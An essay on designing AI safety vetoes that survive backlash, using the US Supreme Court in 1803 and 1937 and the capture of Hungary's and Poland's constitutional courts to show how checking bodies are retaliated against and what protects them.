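# Designing AI safety vetoes that survive backlash from powerful opponents

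## What a safety veto is and how its opponents fight back

A safety veto is the power to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on safety grounds. The checking body is the court, agency, board or committee that holds this power, and the target is the company, government or other actor that it stops. A veto is fairly easy to write into a law or company charter but harder to keep, because a target that has just lost a lot of money or power has a strong reason to attack the checking body, and often has the means.

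AI offers little experience to learn from. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a paper that rates several oversight regimes, stated that no institution could compel a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models) to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. California's SB 53 requires these labs to report incidents but gives nobody authority over what they deploy. That changed in June 2026, when the US government issued an order against two Anthropic models. This is only one case, while courts, regulators and central banks have a much longer record.

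### Four forms of veto

Under approval before release, the form of veto used for new medicines, a developer may not release a model until the checking body agrees. Much of its strength comes from the default rule that the model stays unreleased if the body does nothing, so even a slow or frightened agency still blocks the release.

An order to withdraw a model after release has the opposite default, since the model stays on the market unless the body acts. By then the target has revenue to lose and customers who may take its side.

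A halt to training comes earliest and will be the hardest for outsiders to police, because a training run involves no public event like a launch. One proposal is to build the veto into hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that enforce rules on AI chips and can fall back to a more restrictive "baseline ruleset" when the current rules expire. If every approver must consent to new rules, any one of them can stall the whole industry by refusing. The paper treats this as a possibly desirable feature. It suggests separating research chips from deployment chips, so that a veto would freeze development but leave existing services running. It adds that major states would probably not accept being excluded indefinitely from frontier research.

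Finally, a company's board can refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A board needs no new law to do this, but it depends on staff and investors, who may side with the managers.

### Durable and symbolic vetoes

A veto is durable if the checking body uses it when its conditions are met, the target obeys, and the body can use it again afterwards. A symbolic veto exists on paper, but the body never uses it when it matters, or the target ignores or removes it when the body uses it.

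In *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, the legal scholar Versteeg (2026) similarly proposes testing whether courts can constrain political actors when it matters most without suffering retaliation. Durability as defined above is a little looser, since a veto can still count as durable if it was attacked and the attack failed. Versteeg also distinguishes independence from having the last word. Canada's parliament can override its Supreme Court, yet most observers still regard that court as independent. So a lawful override of one decision need not make a veto symbolic. The warning sign is a change, made after an unwelcome decision, that leaves the body less able to make another.

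A veto can become symbolic if using it provokes retaliation. Russia's Constitutional Court, created by a 1991 law, ruled against several of President Boris Yeltsin's measures, including a merger of the security and interior ministries. Yeltsin suspended the court in 1993. According to Versteeg, it was less able to constrain the executive when it returned.

A veto can also become symbolic through anticipatory restraint, when a checking body chooses not to say no because it expects retaliation. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) gives an example from 1969, described by Carl Weigand, acting chief of air pollution control in an industrial corner of Indiana. A company there had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and the pollution rules went unenforced, although nobody repealed them or dismissed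 an inspector.

Some proposals for AI vetoes pass over the dangers that a veto will be disobeyed or won't survive. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want universities, funders and other institutions to have a formal power to halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military or other abusive use. They contrast this with ethics statements and impact assessments, which document a risk but don't change who makes the decision. In their appendix's toy model, the enforceable share of responsibility without a veto is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each one coordinates. At their default values (α = 0.95, n = 6), the share is about 13 percent. With a veto, they set it to 100 percent by assumption. Sahoo and colleagues do call for narrow triggers, appeals and protection against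 retaliation, but it is doubtful that everyone would obey the veto and that it would survive, as the 100 percent figure assumes.

### What retaliation looks like

Retaliation is action by the target or its allies to punish, weaken, replace or abolish the checking body after a decision. The political scientists Epstein and Knight, in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, list about ten ways in which governments do this to courts. With the methods open to companies and investors added, the main forms are these:

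- Dismissal: removing the people who made the decision. In Kansas in 2016, campaigners tried to unseat four state Supreme Court justices over rulings on the death penalty, abortion and school funding. The voters kept them.
- Court packing: changing the number or selection of judges in order to change how a court rules. Arizona went from five justices to seven in 2016 and Georgia from seven to nine.
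- Jurisdiction stripping: taking a class of cases or decisions away from the body.
- Budget cuts: leaving the power in place and removing the money to exercise it. North Carolina's legislature halved its chief justice's administrative budget while the state ran a surplus.
- Blocked appointments: keeping seats empty until the body cannot function or its majority changes.
- Non-compliance: carrying on as if there had been no decision.
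- Personal sanctions: going after individual officials, their careers, their assets or their families.
- Mass resignation or withdrawal of investment: staff or investors leave, or threaten to, so that enforcing the decision would wreck the thing it governs.

The state examples come from Versteeg. The categories overlap. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) treats adding seats as only one of several ways to pack a court.

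Opponents can also make threats before the decision. Twelve US senators wrote to Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, when they expected him to seek an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* (Yildiz and Yüksel, 2025) reports that the letter threatened Khan and his family, but he requested the warrant anyway.

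Quieter methods may be just as effective. *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* traces the careers of about 400 judges. Those who had held Japan's armed forces or the US bases there unconstitutional, or had rejected electoral maps that favored the ruling party, had worse careers than other judges, even after controlling for proxies for seniority, intelligence, effort and ideology. This kind of retaliation needs no new law, and the public would probably never notice it.

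### When retaliation pays

A simple model covers most of these cases. Let G be what the target gains if it removes the block, p the chance that retaliation succeeds, and C the cost of trying. The target retaliates when p × G exceeds C. The numbers below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Situation | G | p | p × G | C | Does retaliation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended block, weakly protected body | 10 | 60% | 6 | 2 | Yes |
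| Same block, members with secure terms | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| 60-day block, weakly protected body | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 2 | No |

Secure terms lower p, the chance of success. With 10 billion at stake and a cost of 2 billion, the break-even chance is 20 percent, so the protection has to push p below that. A shorter block lowers G, the amount at stake. This remedy is more fragile than it looks in the table, because G climbs back toward 10 billion if the target expects the body to keep renewing the 60-day block.

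The cost C depends largely on who would object. Versteeg reviews two kinds of explanation. In the first, broad public support for a court means that politicians who attack it lose votes. In the second, the court does something its opponents need. For instance, Egypt's president Anwar Sadat set up an independent constitutional court to attract foreign investors, and attacking it would have put that investment at risk. Both kinds of protection can weaken. A court that always favors the same side has few defenders left when the other side takes power. South Africa's Constitutional Court did better early on, in one account Versteeg cites, because it struck down both old apartheid laws and new laws passed by the African National Congress.

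Some evidence supports the direction of the model's predictions. *The Origins of Institutional Crises in Latin America* covers clashes between presidents, legislatures and courts in 18 countries from 1995 to 2005, and finds that crises increase with the stakes and the expected chance of success. The model leaves out that real targets also act from anger, or attack to frighten other checking bodies even when the attack itself leaves them worse off.

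Suppose the checking body assigns a value of 3 to making this block stand and 10 to keeping its power to block future cases, in arbitrary units. In the table's first situation, it knows the target will retaliate and has a 60 percent chance of winning. Blocking therefore gives it a 40 percent chance of gaining 3 and a 60 percent chance of losing 10, for an expected result of 1.2 − 6 = −4.8. Saying nothing gives it zero, so it says nothing, and the target keeps its 10 billion without spending the 2 billion that retaliation would have cost.

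If the body has secure terms, the target does not attack, and blocking is worth the full 3. Without secure terms, blocking makes sense only if the body values this one block above 15, which is more than all its future blocks together. A body might well judge an AI system dangerous enough for that, but it would have to be confident of the danger, and a body that has avoided fights for years may find it hard to start with the largest one.

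### Decisions that leave no record

If every checking body could foresee retaliation perfectly, there would be no retaliation to observe. Epstein and Knight raise this as a problem for theories of strategic judging, because attacks on courts happen regularly. They answer that judges are often wrong about what their opponents want or will do, and that some judges accept a reprisal because it looks mild enough to bear. The visible attacks are therefore an unrepresentative subset of all conflicts, limited to those in which someone miscalculated or chose to accept the reprisal.

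For the same reason, a lack of visible conflict is hard to interpret. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran noted that Congress rarely held hearings on US regulatory agencies and hardly looked at their budgets. Others took this as proof that the agencies were independent, but it fits equally well with agencies so responsive to Congress that it did not need to use its "club behind the door."

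Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to tell the two apart. From 1964 to 1976 the commission's mix of cases followed the views of the senators who oversaw it, with more consumer-credit cases when the subcommittee leaned toward consumer activism. Then almost the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election. The commission had many proceedings under way and could not adjust to the new members in time. Congress punished it between 1979 and 1981 by halting its planned rule on advertising to children, stopping its most controversial investigations and curbing its powers. The earlier agreement between the commission and the senators need not mean that the commission feared punishment, however. Weingast and Moran themselves describe a decade of cooperation, and the commission's chairman from 1977 had been the Senate committee's chief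 of staff.

In 2009, the political scientist Clark's *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* estimated how many more federal laws the US Supreme Court would have struck down if members of Congress had not introduced bills to limit the courts' power. The study counted every such bill introduced between 1877 and 2006, and compared each year's total with the number of federal laws the Court struck down the following year. The Court tended to strike down fewer laws after years with more of these bills. It struck down 284 laws in the period, and Clark's model predicts about 143 more had there been no such bills.

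That figure is a regression estimate of events that never happened, and fear of retaliation may explain only part of it. Clark argues that the justices read the bills as news about their public standing, whether or not Congress would ever pass them. The bills had the most effect when the Court and Congress were ideologically aligned, which supports this reading. Justices who feared enactment should have worried most when Congress was ideologically opposed to them. The lesson for safety vetoes is that even a threat nobody expects to be carried out can apparently make a body use its veto less often.

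Yildiz and Yüksel coded the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on torture and inhuman treatment from 1967 to 2023. They found that the court similarly showed more restraint on issues that governments had marked as sensitive, even though the ban on such treatment is absolute.

Sometimes officials say they held back. *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health policymaking?* reports that South African trade officials told interviewers their government delayed plain tobacco packaging by about two years while it waited for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's version. Canada abandoned a similar plan in the 1990s after tobacco companies threatened to claim compensation, according to *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*.

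The tobacco company Philip Morris brought investment claims against Australia and Uruguay and lost both. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) argues that this refutes the idea that such claims frighten governments. The losses are good evidence that governments which persisted could win, but they do not show that no other government waited to regulate. A two-year delay is worth money to a cigarette company even if it loses the case.

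The political scientist Debnam (1975) objected more generally that the concept of a "nondecision" confuses covert control with a general bias in the system, and has not become a useful analytic tool. The warning is fair, since anyone can attribute any silence to fear. A claim of anticipatory restraint needs evidence, such as testimony, a delay that tracks a threat, or a shift in a body's decisions when the threat changes. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether an unused veto was unnecessary or its holder was afraid to use it.

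In the cases that follow, courts, tribunals, agencies and company boards faced presidents, parliaments, companies or groups of states that could strike back. Enough evidence survives to trace the methods both sides used. Some of the bodies kept their power and others lost it, which allows comparison. However, famous clashes are overrepresented and bodies that kept quiet are largely missing, so the share that survived can't be used to estimate a new AI veto's chances.

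## The US Supreme Court in 1803 and 1937: giving way and keeping the power

The US Supreme Court controls neither the army nor the budget. Alexander Hamilton pointed this out in 1788 to reassure people who feared the new court, but this lack of control also makes the Court easy to attack. Congress can change the number of justices by ordinary law, and the Court relies on the executive to enforce its rulings. In 1803 and 1937, the Court faced a hostile president whose party controlled Congress. Both times it gave the president the result he wanted and kept its own powers.

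### Marbury and Stuart

In February 1801, in the last weeks of President John Adams's term, his Federalist party passed a law that created sixteen circuit judgeships and ended the justices' duty to "ride circuit", or travel the country to hold trials. Federal judges serve "during good Behaviour", in practice for life. The Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States (2021) quotes the new president, Thomas Jefferson, complaining that the Federalists had "retired into the Judiciary as a strong hold." In March 1802 Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law, abolishing the sixteen judgeships and requiring the justices to ride circuit again.

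Congress worried that the Court would strike down the repeal. It therefore passed another act that abolished the Court's August term and kept the justices from meeting for fourteen months, according to the reference entry *Judiciary Acts of 1802*. No justice lost a seat or a salary.

In the meantime the justices had to decide whether to ride circuit again. According to *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), they discussed it by letter, and only Samuel Chase wanted to refuse and protest in public. The justices quietly went back to riding circuit. Federalist lawyers argued in the circuit courts that the repeal was unconstitutional, but typically dropped the claim after a private talk with the justice in charge. So the justices had conceded much of the dispute before the Court heard a case about it.

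The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Marbury v. Madison*, a case about a minor post, on February 24, 1803. President Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace and signed his commission, but nobody had delivered it, and Jefferson's secretary of state, James Madison, would not hand it over. Marbury asked the Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a legal duty. Madison might well have ignored such an order, since the government was already being uncooperative. Two State Department clerks objected to testifying, the attorney general wanted time to consider whether he had to answer, and the Senate refused to supply its records.

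Chief Justice John Marshall took the questions in an order that let him criticize the administration without giving it anything to disobey. He wrote that Marbury had a right to his commission and that mandamus was the proper remedy. But Marbury had come straight to the Supreme Court, and the Constitution lets cases start there only if they involve a state or a foreign diplomat. A section of the Judiciary Act of 1789 seemed to add mandamus cases to that list. Marshall held that Congress could not do this, that the section was void, and that courts must refuse to apply any law that conflicts with the Constitution. The Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress while denying Marbury his remedy. Jefferson lost nothing, because the section it struck down had enlarged the Court's own powers.

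Six days later, in *Stuart v. Laird*, the Court considered the repeal. Hugh Stuart had lost a contract suit in one of the abolished courts, and its replacement was enforcing the judgment. Charles Lee, who had also represented Marbury, argued for Stuart that Congress could not throw out sixteen judges "at a stroke" by abolishing their courts. He added that the justices had no right to sit as trial judges, because no act of Congress could extend the Supreme Court's original jurisdiction. The Court had just accepted a similar argument in *Marbury*.

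Justice William Paterson dealt with all this in a few paragraphs, without mentioning the sixteen judges. He held that Congress may move a case from one lower court to another, and that justices could ride circuit because years of practice had settled the question. The practice came from the same 1789 act as the section that Marshall had just declared void.

The justices may have acted out of fear. The Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States cites one scholar who thinks they calculated that striking down the repeal would guarantee retaliation, and another who calls the decision "an exercise in self-preservation." They also had a respectable legal reason for silence, since Laird's lawyer had argued that the case depended only on the transfer. But Marshall, who took no part because he had tried the case in the lower court, seems to have had doubts. In an 1823 letter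 he wrote ironically of the distinction between "removing the Judge from the office, and removing the office from the Judge." As Gillman and colleagues note, the justices never said publicly whether the repeal was constitutional, and the sixteen judges stayed out of office. A rule against dismissing officials gives them little protection if the legislature can abolish their posts.

Giving way did not prevent retaliation either. On March 12, 1804, the House of Representatives impeached Chase, a fierce Federalist partisan, over his conduct of two politically sensitive trials and his electioneering from the bench. Republicans held 25 of the 34 Senate seats, and conviction needed a two-thirds majority, or 23 votes. The U.S. Senate's *Impeachment Trial of Justice Samuel Chase, 1804-05* records that at least six Republicans joined the nine Federalists in voting not guilty on every article, so no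 article can have had more than 19 guilty votes. A majority voted guilty on three of the eight articles, so only the two-thirds rule saved him. His acquittal on March 1, 1805, effectively ended Congress's attempts to remove judges for opinions it disliked. The Court's restraint in 1803 may have helped Chase, because Republican leaders might have found the four more votes they needed if the Court had put sixteen Federalist judges back in office.

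*Marbury*'s claim of power drew little comment at the time, according to a reference entry also titled *Marbury v. Madison*, though the decision is now considered a masterstroke. The Court did not strike down another major federal law until *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. The veto over Congress had survived, but for half a century there was little evidence that the Court would use it against anyone who could retaliate.

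### Roosevelt's plan

By the 1930s the Court was using its veto often. In 1935 and 1936 it struck down the main industrial and farm laws of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression, along with a railroad pension law and parts of a coal law. It also ruled, in *Humphrey's Executor*, that Roosevelt could not freely dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Four justices were reliably conservative and three were liberal, so the outcome usually depended on Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts.

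| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1, 1936 | In *Morehead v. Tipaldo* the Court rejects New York's minimum wage for women, 5–4, with Roberts in the majority |
| November 3, 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election, carrying every state but two |
| December 19, 1936 | The justices vote privately on a similar Washington State law in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* and split 4–4, with Justice Harlan Stone ill and Roberts now in favor of the law |
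| February 5, 1937 | Roosevelt announces his plan for the Court |
| March 29, 1937 | The Court announces *Parrish*, upholding the minimum wage 5–4 |
| April 12, 1937 | In the Labor Board cases, the Court upholds the federal law protecting unions |
| May 18, 1937 | Justice Willis Van Devanter, one of the four conservatives, announces his retirement |
| May 24, 1937 | The Court upholds Social Security |
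| July 22, 1937 | The Senate votes 70–20 to send Roosevelt's bill back to committee |

The plan would have let Roosevelt add one justice for each justice over seventy who did not retire, with as many as six added at once and a limit of fifteen on the Court. Roosevelt first presented it as help for an overworked Court, which few people believed. Congress had changed the number of justices for political reasons before. In 1866 it shrank the Court so that President Andrew Johnson could not fill vacancies.

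The spring rulings took away Roosevelt's best argument, since he no longer needed new justices to protect his program. Van Devanter's retirement also gave him a seat to fill without any new law. Polls showed support for the plan falling after the labor decision and the retirement. But opposition in Congress and among the public had been fierce before *Parrish*, so the Court's rulings don't fully explain the bill's defeat.

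### Did the Court back down?

Many people at the time thought so, including Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, who accused Roberts of a somersault. Frankfurter later joined the Court, became Roberts's friend and changed his mind. After Roberts died, Frankfurter published a memorandum that Roberts had given him ten years earlier (Frankfurter, *Mr. Justice Roberts*, 1955).

Roberts gave a technical explanation. In *Adkins* (1923), the Court had struck down a minimum wage for women. When New York defended its own law in *Tipaldo*, it argued that the law was different and did not ask the Court to overrule *Adkins*. Roberts thought the laws did not really differ, so he followed the precedent. *Parrish* did challenge *Adkins* directly, and Roberts voted to hear it in the week of October 5, 1936. He overheard a colleague ask, "What is the matter with Roberts?" In December he voted to uphold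 the law in *Parrish*. Stone was ill, but the justices knew he would vote the same way, and they held the case until he recovered.

The dates support Roberts on the narrow point. He voted seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the plan can't have caused that vote. He had voted to hear the case earlier still, before the election. Frankfurter added that Roberts had written the 1934 opinion in *Nebbia v. New York*, which upheld state control of milk prices and undermined the reasoning of *Adkins*.

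The memorandum has weaknesses, though. Roberts wrote it more than eight years after the events, to answer an accusation against him. He had joined an opinion in *Tipaldo* that defended *Adkins* in principle, and he admitted that he should have written separately. In *A reaffirmation*, the legal scholar Richard Friedman defends the memorandum as genuine but notes that other scholars have often found its explanation inadequate.

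The best evidence for a change under pressure is the justices' votes. *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) examined every case that divided the Court from early 1932 to mid-1941. Roberts sided with all three liberals in 18 percent of divided cases in the term that began in October 1935, and in 73 percent the following term. His agreement with the four conservatives as a bloc fell from 68 to 18 percent. Each term had only about thirty such cases, but a shift that large is very unlikely to be chance. The paper's model estimated that the change came near the start of the 1936 term, around Roosevelt's re-election and before his court-packing plan.

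Their data can't show why he moved. The historian Barry Cushman argues that the early New Deal laws were badly drafted and badly defended, and that later ones gave the Court less to object to. In the Social Security cases, two of the four conservatives voted to uphold old-age pensions, which is hard to explain as a surrender by Hughes and Roberts. But Ho and Quinn find that Roberts apparently drifted back to the right after 1937. Better-written laws would not obviously produce a sudden change followed by a retreat. (The evidence for the retreat is weaker, because so many of the justices they compare him with were new.)

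Scholars also disagree about how much reason the justices had to be afraid. Cushman believes they knew by late February that opponents could block the bill in the Senate. William Leuchtenburg, the leading historian on the other side, thinks some version could have passed well into the spring. Roberts later told Congress that he had been fully conscious of the strain and threat the plan created.

Political pressure seems most likely to have influenced the Court mainly through the election and the anger that *Tipaldo* had aroused in both parties, and less through the plan itself. The plan could more plausibly have affected the labor and Social Security rulings, which came while the bill was pending.

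### Yielding, fighting or being overridden

After 1937, the Court almost entirely gave up one of its jobs, checking federal economic regulation. It struck down no law for exceeding Congress's power over interstate commerce until 1995. But it continued to strike down laws in other fields, and in 1954 it ruled against school segregation despite furious opposition.

Continuing to fight in 1937 would probably not have saved the Court's economic veto either. Roosevelt appointed five justices by 1940, and Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term change overwhelmingly to his appointees. Resistance might have delayed the change for a few years, but Roosevelt might then have expanded the Court to fifteen members, setting an example for every later president.

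A court can often accept this because legal questions come back. If it avoids an issue this year, another party will raise it later, perhaps when the president is weaker or the facts are better. It can also correct itself, as it did when *Parrish* overruled *Adkins* after fourteen years. The delay still harms the people in the case. Women in Washington, D.C., did not get back the wages they had lost under *Adkins*.

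Even for a court, waiting can sometimes destroy what is at stake. In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to protect its land from the state of Georgia, and the Court held that it had no jurisdiction. A year later the Court ruled that Georgia's criminal laws did not apply on Cherokee land, but it had little ability to make the state comply. Some contemporaries thought the Court was wary of provoking Georgia while South Carolina was claiming a right to nullify federal law. In 1838 the federal government drove most of the Cherokee from their land, and a better precedent later could not reverse the removal.

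A body with a safety veto may face this kind of case more often. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy them, and no later decision can recall every copy. In the earlier example, a checking body with a 40 percent chance of surviving a fight did better to yield because it valued this block at 3 and its future blocks at 10. Now suppose the release would do permanent damage. If the body yielded, its later vetoes would have less to protect and be worth only 4. Fighting is still worth 40 percent of 13 (3 plus 10), or 5.2, so the body should fight even though it will probably lose.

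This reasoning is easy to abuse. A body that treats every release as irreversible will fight too often and may no longer exist when a really irreversible case arrives. It needs good evidence about the particular system, and Marshall's method can't replace that evidence. An agency following his method could announce that it has the power to block dangerous models, then find a technical reason not to block the one in front of it. If that model is as dangerous as the agency believes, the agency will have failed at its job even though it kept its power.

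An agency can also lose by being overridden. For example, a legislature might let one release go ahead over the agency's objection but leave its powers and members alone. The harm may be the same as if the agency had yielded, but the agency does not have to misstate the risk, and the public can see who accepted it. The US Supreme Court can rarely be overridden this way in constitutional cases. One witness told the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States that because the Constitution is so hard to amend, changing the judges is the only practical way to overturn the Court's decisions. Roosevelt targeted the judges for much the same reason.

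## The constitutional courts of Hungary and Poland: disabled by legal means

Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed in a Senate that his own party controlled. In Hungary after 2010, the governing party could amend the constitution alone, and its members voted together. Poland's government after 2015 could pass ordinary laws but not amend the constitution, so it obstructed the court with procedural rules and ignored rulings it disliked. Both courts still exist, and later governments have been trying to repair them.

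### Hungary: a tax ruling and the reply

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 68 percent of the seats in parliament with roughly 52 percent of the vote, according to The European Conservative. That was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. In July Fidesz changed how parliament chose Constitutional Court judges. Until then, a committee with one member from each party had nominated judges and two-thirds of parliament had to approve them, so a government normally needed some opposition support. Fidesz gave parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, and could then both nominate and elect judges alone.

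That summer parliament also passed a 98 percent tax on public-sector severance pay above a threshold, usually 2 million forints (about $10,000). The Constitutional Court struck the tax down on October 26 because it applied retroactively, to payments received since January. The same day, Fidesz's parliamentary leader proposed ending the Court's power to review such laws, and parliament amended the constitution on November 16.

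This narrowly targeted jurisdiction stripping left the Court able to strike down budget and tax laws only if they violated the right to life and human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of thought and religion, or rights tied to citizenship. The list left out the right to property, the obvious ground for challenging a tax. Parliament passed the severance tax again and extended it back to 2005. In May 2011 the Court struck down most of the retroactive part anyway, reasoning that it offended human dignity, which few tax laws do. The new constitution, in force from 2012, kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of national output, and debt was still around 75 percent in 2026.

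Fidesz then packed the Court in 2011. Parliament enlarged it from 11 judges to 15, and Fidesz filled five seats at once, the four new ones and a vacancy. Judges' terms rose from nine years to twelve, and parliament began choosing the Court's president. The new constitution also ended a rule that had let anyone challenge a law. By 2013 judges chosen by Fidesz held a majority.

Hungary's government removed ordinary judges by cutting their retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 within a year, including many who ran courts. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticized the change. Parliament renamed his court and required its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count, and he lost his post at the end of 2011. Jefferson's party had similarly removed sixteen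 judges in 1802 by abolishing their courts.

The Constitutional Court went on ruling against the government through 2012. In March 2013 parliament responded with another amendment, which repealed all the Court's rulings from before the new constitution took effect. Old cases stayed closed, and the Court later held that it could still use its earlier reasoning, but two decades of rulings were no longer binding. The amendment also wrote into the constitution several rules that the Court had struck down, and barred the Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

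### Why each step was lawful

A two-thirds vote in Hungary's single-chamber parliament was enough to change the constitution, without a referendum or a second vote after an election. When the Court found that a law conflicted with the constitution, Fidesz could therefore change the constitution to fit the law.

In 1995 an earlier parliament had tried to make this harder by requiring a four-fifths vote to set the rules for drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did so in 2010.

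In the earlier model of retaliation, Fidesz's chance of success was close to 100 percent, and retaliating took a few days of parliamentary time and drew some criticism from abroad. No ruling on a matter the government cared about could be safe, however carefully the judges wrote it. Kenya's Supreme Court, which annulled a president's election in 2017 and survived, faced an opponent with less control over the constitution.

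### Poland: five seats

The Polish dispute began with a mistake by the politicians who later defended the court. On October 8, 2015, shortly before an election it expected to lose, the governing majority in the Sejm, the lower house, elected five judges to the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal. Three of the seats would become vacant before the new Sejm met, but the other two would not become vacant until December, so it was the next Sejm's job to fill them.

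The Law and Justice party won the election. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in any of the five judges elected in October. The new Sejm declared all five elections void and chose five judges of its own on December 2, and Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the tribunal ruled that the first three October elections were valid and the last two were not. It accepted two of the new judges and would not let the other three hear cases.

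This left twelve active judges. In late December the Sejm passed a law that required thirteen for a full-bench ruling, up from nine. The tribunal could reach thirteen only by admitting one of the judges it considered unlawful. The law also required a two-thirds majority to strike anything down, and made the tribunal take cases in order of arrival and wait months before hearing them. A challenge to a new law would have to wait behind older cases, so the law might be in force for years before the judges reviewed it.

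On March 9, 2016, the twelve judges struck this law down. They did not follow its rules while reviewing it, because a court that must obey a law while reviewing it can never find that the law wrongly stops it from working. Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government answered that a ruling made without thirteen judges was only an opinion and declined to publish it.

### Why non-publication works

Poland's constitution makes the tribunal's rulings final and requires their immediate publication in the official gazette. A ruling takes effect on the day it is published. But the prime minister's office controls the gazette, so the government could keep a ruling against itself from taking effect by not publishing it.

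Other methods of retaliation require passing a law or publicly dismissing an official, but the failure to publish left hardly anything to challenge. Prosecutors could have investigated it, but the justice minister had just taken charge of the prosecution service, which declined to open a case. In 1803, John Marshall had avoided the danger of being ignored by not issuing an order to Jefferson's government.

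Refusing to publish rulings had limits. Poland's Supreme Court judges declared in April 2016 that courts should respect unpublished rulings, and several city councils did the same. An unpublished ruling against a law can still work if enough judges refuse to apply the law. But the government only needed to wait until the term of the tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, ended in December 2016. His successor, Julia Przyłębska, admitted the three disputed judges. In 2018, when the law concerned was no longer in force, the government finally printed the March 2016 ruling, with a note that the tribunal had issued it unlawfully.

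A safety veto could fail in the same way. If an order against an AI model takes effect only when a minister signs it or an official register lists it, a minister who sides with the developer can block it by doing nothing. Requiring approval before release avoids this problem, because the model stays unreleased until someone approves it.

### What outside bodies did

Two international courts could rule on these events. The European Union's Court of Justice enforces EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals in a wider group of states.

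| Government's action | Outside ruling | Time taken | What it restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary retires judges at 62, January 2012 | EU Court of Justice finds age discrimination, November 2012 | 10 months | A right to return or compensation, with many of the leading posts already filled |
| Hungary removes Baka, January 2012 | Human rights court rules for him, June 2016 | 4½ years | Money, but not his post |
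| Hungary reenacts the severance tax, November 2010 | Human rights court rules for a taxed civil servant, May 2013 | 2½ years | Compensation, but not the Court's power over taxes |
| Poland retires Supreme Court judges at 65, July 2018 | EU Court of Justice issues a temporary order, October 2018 | 3½ months | The judges' posts |
| Poland seats three disputed judges, December 2015 | Human rights court finds a panel with one of them unlawful, May 2021; EU Court of Justice finds the tribunal not independent, December 2025 | 5½ and 10 years | No seats |

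The one clear success came from a temporary order issued while the case was still under way. The Polish judges had been out for a few months and could return to work. In Hungary the final judgment came fairly quickly, but the government had already appointed replacements, and reinstating the old judges would have meant dismissing the new ones.

The European Commission began formal talks with Poland in January 2016, and in December 2017 it started the EU procedure that can end in a loss of voting rights. This procedure needs the agreement of all other member states at a crucial stage, and Hungary and Poland protected each other. The EU had more influence when it withheld money. In December 2022 it froze €6.3 billion for Hungary, and it also held back recovery funds from both countries. The following year, Hungary gave its judicial council more power and gained access to about €10 billion,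 but Fidesz's judges stayed on the Constitutional Court.

In early 2024 the Commission released up to €137 billion to Poland after a change of government, although the tribunal had not changed. The scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele think this was too fast, according to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026). They want the EU to pay only when reforms are law and officials are applying them. Freezing the money may have worked mainly by giving the opposition an argument. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in 2026, had promised to bring the funds home.

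### Poland since 2023: the same weapon in other hands

Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice in December 2023. In March 2024 the Sejm declared that the tribunal was unlawfully composed, and the government stopped publishing its rulings. The government had a better argument than Szydło's had, because the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against one of the disputed appointments. But the constitution requires publication and makes no exception for rulings that the government considers invalid. Many of the rulings were also directed at the government, so it was deciding in its own favor.

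Parliament passed laws in 2024 to rebuild the tribunal, but Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, who is also aligned with Law and Justice, resisted the coalition's attempt to fill the empty seats. After the Sejm elected new judges in 2026, he refused to take most of their oaths. Jaraczewski (2026) calls taking the oath a largely ceremonial act in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*. Nawrocki did take some oaths, including Sławomir Patyra's in July (Do Rzeczy, *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK*, 2026). When the Sejm chose Maciej Berek, a former minister under Tusk, Nawrocki asked for documents about Berek's legal career and set no date for the oath, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026).

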